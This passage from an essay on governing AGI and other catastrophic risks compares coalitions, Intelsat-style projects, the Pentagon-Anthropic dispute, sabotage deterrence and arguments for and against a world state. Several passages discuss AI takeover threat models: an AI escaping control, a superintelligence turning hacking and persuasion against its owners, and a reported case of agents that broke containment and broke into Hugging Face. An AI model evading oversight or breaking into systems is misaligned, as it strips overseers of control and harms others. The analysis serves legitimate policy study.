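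One of the researchers behind the prevention treaty has conceded that the first version did not deal with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the Canadian example, a $15 billion penalty would outweigh the American offer. But the remaining members would have to impose it on a friendly country while a superpower was threatening them too. Each departure would also make membership less valuable, and so make the next member cheaper to buy off.

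More fundamentally, the researcher argues, the coalition would need leaders who were deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its people, or at best to place them under another country's permanent control, would not give up its membership for a lower tariff. Few governments seem that worried yet, judging by the priorities they gave the UN before its Geneva meeting.

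## The first developer of AGI as a world government

Whoever first builds superintelligence might not need to bargain with a coalition, because no other country could resist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government in this way, even if nobody planned it. They hold their conclusions weakly and think it's also possible that progress will be slow enough for governments to adapt, or that AI will escape everyone's control.

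Their argument has four steps:

1. A project builds AGI that obeys instructions. Somebody has to decide whose instructions count, and the most obvious arrangement gives the final say to the project's governing board.
2. The project puts its AGI to work on AI research. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, which speeds up the next improvement. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion.
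3. The project soon has superintelligence, while its rivals still have much weaker systems.
4. The project uses its superintelligence to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed or sabotage rival projects. It could still choose to share its power, but nobody could make it do so.

### Fast, sustained and concentrated progress

The argument works only if progress is fast, continues for a long time and happens mostly inside one project. Suppose the leading project's AI takes six months to double its ability at AI research. The next doubling is harder because the easy improvements have gone, but the AI now works twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long, and the project completes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in less than two years. If each doubling takes 2.5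 times as much work, progress slows and ten doublings take nearly 17 years.

In the fast case, a rival that stays three months behind the leader falls further behind in ability. It has about 70 per cent of the leader's ability at first, but about a sixteenth when the leader finishes its tenth doubling.

Some evidence suggests that progress could be this fast. "TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean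 that self-improving AI is the core of its business plan.

But AI can't yet run the whole process. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

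It is harder to judge whether progress would continue for long, because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better methods have contributed more to recent gains than additional computing power. AI researchers might therefore make a lot of progress with existing chips. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments need ever more of it, progress will eventually have to wait for new chip factories, which take years to build.

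Concentration is the condition that fits present evidence worst. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The best open Chinese models are only some months behind. Several rival companies each hold part of America's computing power, and none of them makes everything it needs. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, so its suppliers could interrupt its progress. But if progress became as fast as in the example, a lead of a few months could still be enough.

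### Four possible owners

MacAskill compares a company, one government, a coalition of democracies and the UN as possible owners of the first AGI.

| Owner | What might prevent it from dominating others | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its own government | Competition and innovation | The chief executive or a few shareholders take control |
| One government | Foreign threats of war, or of withholding chipmaking equipment | Public authority and better security | Dictatorship |
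| Coalition of democracies | Its members' power to check one another | No single country has full control | Slow decisions, and more people who could leak secrets |
| United Nations | Vetoes in the Security Council | Broadest legitimacy | Deadlock, and concessions to authoritarian governments |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the coalition. He and Hadshar illustrate one reason with a simple model. If the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to become a dictator, and four such leaders would all have to agree to turn the project into a dictatorship, the chance of that happening falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This figure holds only if the leaders' characters are unrelated, but the same political movement may win elections in several countries at once. It also doesn't hold if one member can outvote the other three.

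Forethought's case against including every country is weaker. It cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people in 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Forethought also argues that replacing one ruler with an electorate of 100 million adds far more moral diversity, in proportion, than going from hundreds of millions of people to eight billion. That may be true of the range of opinions on the project's board, but a Nigerian whose country had no vote still could not remove the people in charge. Forethought's practical argument is stronger, since the United States would be very unlikely to accept a project in which the rest of the world could outvote it.

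### Washington against Anthropic

MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely owner to rule the world, because its government can monitor it and seize control if necessary. The American government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best test of this claim so far.

Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make companies give priority to national defence. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it more often uses for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain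 risk'*). Anthropic says the decision cost it billions of dollars in business.

Anthropic and the government have each won part of their dispute in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked both a government-wide ban on the company and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation of the company under a different law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

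Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

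The American government can do a leading AI company a lot of damage, as its export restrictions in June also did. But the Pentagon did not persuade the company to drop its own restrictions, and the government did not seize the models. The dispute did not keep investors away either. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) describes the IPO as the largest in history.

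A government that thought a company was about to become more powerful than the state would presumably go much further. But it would have to notice in time, and the leading companies haven't released their strongest models. The dispute also makes it less obvious that a government would be the safer owner, because the company wanted to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and the government wanted to remove them. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how to defend the country.

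### How Intelsat worked

MacAskill's model for a coalition is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set it up. In 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in response. The United States was ahead in communications satellites, and a global system would also help it win friends in poor countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but American officials expected it to serve mainly rich countries.

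In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to work with other countries on a global system. Telecommunications companies and the general public each owned half its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. American officials negotiated with a small group of allies because they feared that the Soviet Union would delay talks at the UN and that poor countries would demand one vote each. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

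COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members invested money and had votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, 8.5 extra points were enough, so the Europeans couldn't block these decisions permanently.

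The arrangement worked well. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The allies had accepted American control partly because the interim agreement promised new negotiations. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40 per cent, and COMSAT handed over management by 1979. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

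### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's proposal for AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the allies would influence a few major decisions and the United States would make the rest.

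The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would belong to all countries that kept the rules. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries would get votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

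Suppose the United States wants to release a new model, and the other founders have equal shares of about 1.9 per cent. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan support the release, which brings the total to 59.5 per cent. India, which has bought 8 per cent, also supports it, which raises the total to 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. But the proposal fails because only five of the nine founders are in favour and six are needed.

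The result would be different under the draft treaty that MacAskill attaches to the plan, because its voting rule omits the founders' condition. The United States would win this vote, and could win it without any other founder if later members supplied about 15 points. Sales to companies might strengthen its position further. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the American 52 would be more than two-thirds of the remaining 77. The founders' condition is therefore the allies' main formal protection.

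The plan would also put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over once AGI existed, provided that they worked and nobody had secretly copied the models.

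Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did not train large models without permission or attack members. In return they would get cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Half of the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and half by population. Kenya's share would be about 0.06 per cent, so if the project made $10 trillion a year, Kenya would receive around $6 billion, roughly a twentieth of its present GDP. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

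These guarantees would give outsiders a reason not to steal the project's models or race against it. But an outsider such as Kenya could not enforce them and would have no switch. The founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people, and MacAskill concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision.

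### Bostrom's shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a new international organisation might take too long to set up. In 2025 he proposed "open global investment" instead. One or more companies would build AGI, probably in the United States, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom would rather rely on property law, which courts have applied for centuries, than on untested rules written for AGI. He also expects foreign investors to have slightly less reason to race against a company they partly own.

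Ownership would still be very unequal, but Bostrom replies that a project owned by the American government would exclude nearly 96 per cent of humanity. He uses the Gini index, on which 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The government project scores 0.96, even if all Americans have an equal stake in it, while worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

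Anthropic's sale of shares resembles what Bostrom proposed, but owning part of the company brings little control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. If a Brazilian pension fund bought a tenth of the ordinary voting shares, it would share in the profits but have less than 5 per cent of the votes and no say in electing most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Bostrom's model allows shares to carry unequal votes, though ideally he would like control to be widespread too.

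The Pentagon dispute shows another weakness. The government took business worth billions from Anthropic, by the company's account, without nationalising anything, so a promise not to nationalise would not have helped. But a court blocked the broadest measures, which supports Bostrom's view that existing law offers real protection. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for endangering everyone. Bostrom replies that governments could tax them more heavily, though not at rates close to 100 per cent.

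### Why rivals might not wait

A government that expected to lose its independence might attack an AGI project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage already deters countries from seeking dominance through AI. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival might first spy on a project and hack its training runs, then disable its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres.

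Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a probability *p* that an American project will give the United States lasting control over China, which they count as a loss of 100. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 40 per cent chance of starting a war, which they count as a loss of 60. Attacking reduces the expected loss from American control by 50*p* but adds an expected loss of 24 from war, so China attacks if *p* is above 48 per cent.

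The United States could deter the attack in this example by spreading the project over many well-protected sites. If an attack had only a 20 per cent chance of success, it would prevent an expected loss of at most 20, which is less than the attack would cost. Guarantees like MacAskill's would have the same effect if they convinced China that it would lose 40 instead of 100. But hardening the sites would also make it safer for the United States to seek dominance, whereas guarantees would reduce what China had to fear from that dominance.

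Critics doubt that such deterrence would be stable. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas here a country would have to strike first to stop something it could observe only poorly. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. A breakthrough in training methods might be invisible from outside, so China could miss the real danger or bomb a harmless project.

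Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined country for long. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. An AI project could similarly recover from an attack if it kept copies of its models in several places. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but they would not help a government judge how close its rival was to superintelligence.

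### Obstacles to rule by one project

The first project might lose its lead because its methods spread. Researchers change jobs, and a spy who copied a finished model would save a rival years of work. MacAskill therefore wants very strong security, but Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors have reached similar abilities at similar times without needing to steal one another's models. If this continues, several powerful AGI owners will have to bargain with one another.

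Superintelligence might also take a long time to produce physical power. Suppose a project starts with a million capable robots and needs as many as there are human workers, about 3.6 billion. That requires nearly 12 doublings, which would take about 12 years if the number doubled every year, or three if it doubled every three months. In the meantime, other countries would have armies, and some would have nuclear missiles on hard-to-find submarines. A project might overcome this disadvantage through hacking, persuasion or new weapons that need few factories. Nobody knows how well these would work against a government that was expecting them.

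If a coalition gained decisive power, its temporary rules might become permanent. MacAskill's draft requires a new agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The United States kept a similar promise over Intelsat, but it had expected its technological lead to shrink and its allies' bargaining position to improve. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to agree to this if it expected AI to increase its dominance. Intelsat's owners also could not use its satellites to coerce anyone who wanted to renegotiate. With AGI, the allies would need shutdown switches that still worked, or some other way to make a much stronger partner keep its word.

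The argument also depends on the project being able to control what it builds. OpenAI failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were far less capable than a superintelligence would be. A superintelligence with its own aims could use the same advantages in research, hacking and persuasion against its owner. The board's formal authority would then give it little control, whether its members represented a company or nine governments.

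## Whether one coordinator is needed, and whether it would be safe

The world could acquire a central authority through an AGI project that no country could resist. Several scholars argue that humanity needs some form of central authority, while their opponents think a world state would be more dangerous than most of the threats it was meant to prevent.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but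 physicists didn't know in advance that it would.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

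- Governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime.
- States have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A black ball might make mass destruction easy or reward whichever state attacked first. It might also tempt millions of people to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, or cause an accident that nobody foresaw.

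The argument runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, somebody will eventually draw a black ball.
2. People can't prevent this by halting invention or by changing human motives.
3. Two capacities would protect against most black balls: policing that almost never fails, and global governance strong enough to bind every state.
4. The world therefore has a reason to develop both.

If weapons of mass destruction were easy to get and one person in a million would use one, there would be about 8,200 potential attackers worldwide. If police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but perhaps not eight engineered plagues. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's people refused to monitor them, police would miss about 82 potential attackers. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists.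 He therefore thinks policing would sometimes need the backing of global governance.

The policing would be extremely intrusive. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when the AI detects something suspicious. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

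Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the claim that some possible technology would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. He leaves this open, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such technology is possible. He offers a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. On his argument, a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would do as well as a world state.

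### Tännsjö's despots

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö wants a world government even if it has to begin as a dictatorship (*Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, 2019). He had earlier proposed a gradual route, in which the UN would gain an elected parliament while states handed over their armed forces, but he came to think that climate change left no time for this.

Tännsjö argues that global warming threatens civilisation and that free-riding will defeat any treaty to stop it. For a similar reason, no country wants to be the first to give up its sovereignty. He also believes that humanity's survival is worth heavy sacrifices by people alive today. He concludes that somebody should take power first and introduce democracy afterwards.

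His preferred usurper is the Security Council. The idea came to him in 2018, when he saw its members meeting at a Swedish country house and realised they were ordinary people. They would conspire as individuals, hopefully with their governments' tacit support, and no permanent member would use its veto. A worldwide popular movement would back them, though it wouldn't need a majority. In surveys after the Arab Spring, only 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians said they had joined the protests.

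The new rulers would deal only with global warming and its consequences, including the resettlement of refugees. They would enforce their decisions with sanctions and the armies of powerful member states, and no country could secede. Tännsjö expects them to offer elections eventually, because people will accept heavy burdens only if they think everyone is sharing them fairly.

The plan works only if a coup is easier to arrange than a treaty, which is doubtful. An ambassador commands no troops, and a government can dismiss one in a day. The conspirators would need at least the tacit consent of the United States, China and Russia, and if those governments were willing to let somebody else limit their emissions, they could agree on limits themselves. States can break a treaty whenever they like, as Tännsjö would reply, but the powerful ones could also break away from the dictatorship, because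 they would still control the armies its rulers relied on.

The danger may also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. His example of warming that could devastate civilisation was an imagined rise of 15 or 20°C, rather than about 3°C.

### Dufek on planetary defence

In *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, the political theorist Pavel Dufek argues that humanity will need something like a world state if it wants a permanent defence against asteroids. He takes no position on whether a world state is desirable. He is replying to colleagues who hope that a democratic network of cooperating bodies could run such a defence, perhaps with lasers and nuclear weapons.

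Dufek argues that planetary defence would have to take priority over every other goal, including ending world poverty, and that everyone would have to obey decisions about it. But when international bodies overlap and none ranks above the rest, it is unclear whose rules come first, and only an authority with the legal power to coerce could settle that. On his argument, opponents therefore have to choose between local self-government and a planetary defence that takes priority over everything else.

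Dufek's argument overstates what asteroid defence requires, since NASA moved the asteroid Dimorphos without absolute priority or anyone's obedience. The argument is more convincing about who would control the weapons when no asteroid is approaching, because other countries would want binding rules for any weapon that could also hit a city.

He also sees a danger in his own conclusion. An emergency government set up to stop asteroids would never have an obvious moment to disband, because asteroids will always pass near the Earth. Whoever decided what counted as an emergency would in effect be a world sovereign, with influence over many matters unrelated to asteroids.

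### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that a world state will come whether or not anyone sets out to build it. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, defines it as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks two forces lead towards it. People and groups want others to recognise them as having rights and dignity, and they will fight for this. Meanwhile, rivalry between states makes weapons more destructive, so fighting becomes harder to bear. Each stage solves a problem that the one before it left:

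1. **A system of states.** States treat one another as enemies without rights. The strong conquer the weak, and equals exhaust themselves.
2. **A society of states.** States accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars, in which their citizens die.
3. **World society.** States settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has promised to help a country that an aggressor attacks.
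4. **Collective security.** States defend one another but keep their own armed forces.
5. **A world state.** Only the common authority may legitimately use organised force.

Wendt allows for long delays and steps backwards, and says the order is more logical than historical. The theory depends on the claim that people will not permanently accept a system that denies them recognition. Wendt admits that unequal societies have sometimes lasted a very long time, but thinks the desire for recognition eventually undermines them. His claim about weapons is also open to doubt. Since 1945, the most destructive weapons in history have made the great powers more cautious with one another without bringing them any closer to merging.

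Wendt guesses that the process will take another 100 to 200 years. Even if he is right that it will happen, threats that could arrive in the next few decades, such as an engineered virus or superintelligence, will need another solution.

### Kant, Somin and Caplan on world tyranny

In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant warned that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He thought a single power ruling the whole Earth would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant objected above all to a universal monarchy. He considered a world republic of free and equal citizens the ideal, but thought it unattainable in existing conditions and recommended a voluntary federation of republics instead.

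Kant's argument depends on the premise that distance weakens law. Tännsjö answers that this may be true of some matters, which a world government should leave alone, but not of problems that can only be solved globally. Wendt adds that Kant was judging by eighteenth-century technology. Modern surveillance could let a world government enforce its laws in even the most remote villages. That would address Kant's fear of anarchy but make his fear of despotism more serious.

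The law professor Ilya Somin dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders, yet opposes a world state. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and a later version for the Cato Institute, he argues that people can now escape a bad government by emigrating, and that governments behave better because they compete for people and investment. Nobody could emigrate from a world state, so its subjects would lose their best protection and have to trust that it stayed democratic.

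The strength of this argument depends on how well emigration protects people today. Fewer than 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the country of their birth, and those under the worst governments often can't leave. Somin acknowledges that a world state might let people move more freely between its regions, though he doubts it would.

Somin also argues that small risks accumulate. He calculates that a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year would have a 37 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. But 37 per cent is the chance that it would remain democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the risk is 63 per cent, which strengthens his case. A tyrannical world government with the only nuclear weapons could also use one on a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

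Somin thinks a few major powers can solve most global problems together, because each knows the arrangement would collapse without its participation. This is plausible for cutting emissions but less so for engineered viruses, which somebody could release from a country outside the group. He concedes that a world government might turn out to be the only answer to some grave danger.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule over the whole world could last much longer than any regime so far, especially if technology improved surveillance and kept leaders alive. On Econlib (2005), he points out that the worst totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan thinks such regimes are most vulnerable when a new leader takes over, particularly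 when freer countries nearby show that life could be better. A world state would have no neighbours to provide that comparison.

Caplan's argument depends on the premise that totalitarian regimes fall because of outside rivals. North Korea is a counterexample, because the same family has ruled it since 1948 despite having a rich democracy next door. Wendt would also disagree with Caplan, since he argues that a world empire would be unstable even without rivals, because subjects it refused to recognise would eventually try to break away. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a would-be world tyrant must first dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, domestic resistance and social change. On Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at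 least another thousand at only 5 per cent. In the chapter, he put it at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one.

These numbers are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. Uniting the world adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, uniting the world must cut the risk of extinction by at least as much to be worthwhile. An extinction risk of 1 in 3,500 a year adds up to about 25 per cent over a thousand years, so a world state that eliminated it would just break even. One that only halved the risk would break even if the risk were about 1 in 800 a year. Many people who worry about AI think the current risk is higher than that, though it would have to stay that high for centuries. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million a year should agree with Caplan.

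### Many overlapping bodies

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought the choice between a central authority and no authority was often a false one. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems their users had managed successfully for generations. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared scarce water for centuries under rules they enforce themselves. They can easily see whether a neighbour is taking too much, and a court of elected farmers settles disputes every week. Punishments in such systems usually start small and increase if somebody keeps cheating.

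Ostrom called an arrangement with many independent centres of decision *polycentric*. In 2009 she applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and national governments should not wait for a perfect treaty. They could begin with measures that also benefited them locally, such as cleaner air, and learn from one another's mistakes. Her argument depends on people being able to observe one another and having time to learn. Both conditions hold for emissions, but a secret laboratory is much harder to observe, and no one would be left to learn from a mistake that caused extinction.

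International relations scholars have a similar concept, the *regime complex*, which Rhodes and Kemp define as "a constellation of institutions addressing the same international issue". The gaps they found are very uneven:

| Danger | What existing bodies cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Detection, warnings and research on deflection | Preparing for an impact that nobody prevents |
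| Pandemics and biological weapons | Disease surveillance, laboratory safety, animal and plant health | Inspections to enforce the ban on biological weapons |
| Climate change | Science, emissions targets and aid | Any plan for a sudden climate catastrophe |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding moratorium under a biodiversity treaty that the United States has not joined | Binding rules on research or use |
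| Super-volcanic eruptions | Networks of scientists | A responsible global organisation and a standard system of alerts |
| Human-level AI | Safety research and voluntary principles | Direct rules in international law |

Since the 2019 survey, the EU has passed its AI Act and the UN has set up its scientific panel, but no treaty limits how powerful an AI system the United States or China may build.

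Overlapping bodies evidently do better at watching for dangers than at binding governments. Adding networks helps with detection because only one has to succeed. If five independent networks each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing an outbreak early, the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent. But dividing responsibility for prevention is risky when a single failure can be fatal. If five regional authorities each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping every laboratory in their region from releasing a virus, the chance that all five succeed is only 59 per cent.

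Overlap between forums also lets governments choose the one that suits them. Dufek cites scholars who think powerful states exploit this most easily. In AI, a country can already turn to the UN's dialogue, China's WAICO or America's Pax Silica, none of which can overrule the others.

### Limits on a temporary coordinator

A government could accept some central authority for the worst dangers and try to limit that authority in advance. The usual safeguards are a narrow mandate, an expiry date, review by outside courts, shared control of force and a right to leave. Some of these would make the coordinator less able to stop the danger it was created to stop.

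**A narrow mandate** slows a coordinator very little and makes it easier for every country to join. Bostrom would limit the new powers to problems that could devastate civilisation and acts that nearly everyone condemns. A narrow mandate suits asteroid defence, because a mission to deflect an asteroid need not affect anything else. Tännsjö's mandate is formally narrow but broad in practice, because a body that controls emissions must also control much of the world's energy, transport and farming.

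**An expiry date** on emergency powers works best when the danger is temporary. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for a particular crisis and for at most six months, and the system lasted for centuries before Sulla and Julius Caesar took the office without a time limit. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but by then parliament consisted of his supporters, who renewed it. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder by requiring 60 per cent of the National Assembly to vote for each extension of a state of emergency after the first. A similar rule for a world coordinator would let a minority of states end its powers while the danger continued, and a dangerous discovery would remain dangerous after the powers expired.

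Outside courts can correct mistakes, but slowly. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of financing terrorism, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2008, and the Security Council removed him from the list in 2012. A coordinator could preserve speed by acting first and answering to judges later. This would work for asset freezes, which judges can reverse, but not for irreversible actions such as bombing a laboratory that turns out to be harmless.

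**Shared control of force** slows the response if everyone must agree. Bostrom thinks the world might have only hours or days to respond to some discoveries. He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until several independent parties agree to activate it. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a future ruler only has to switch the system on.

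Suppose five parties each hold a key. Each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in time to a justified use and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse.

| Keys required | Chance of acting in a real emergency | Chance of permitting an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One named party's | 90% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five parties to approve an action protects against abuse better than giving one party control, and it also fails less often in emergencies. Shared control therefore need not make the coordinator slower or less reliable. Giving every party a veto is safer still against abuse, but the coordinator would fail to act in two emergencies out of five. These figures assume that the parties judge independently, which they might not do in a panic or if one power had installed friendly governments in the others.

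**A right of exit** is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with a threat that can be stopped only if every country complies. Somin values exit because it restrains rulers, while Tännsjö forbids it because one country's departure could encourage others to stop paying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice, which is how North Korea left. A country that withdrew from an agreement on engineered viruses or superintelligence could resume the work the agreement was meant to stop. Members could allow exit from everything except the ban and the inspections that enforce it, but governments that distrusted the inspectors would then be unable to leave. Leaving an asteroid mission would matter only if the departing country owned the rocket.
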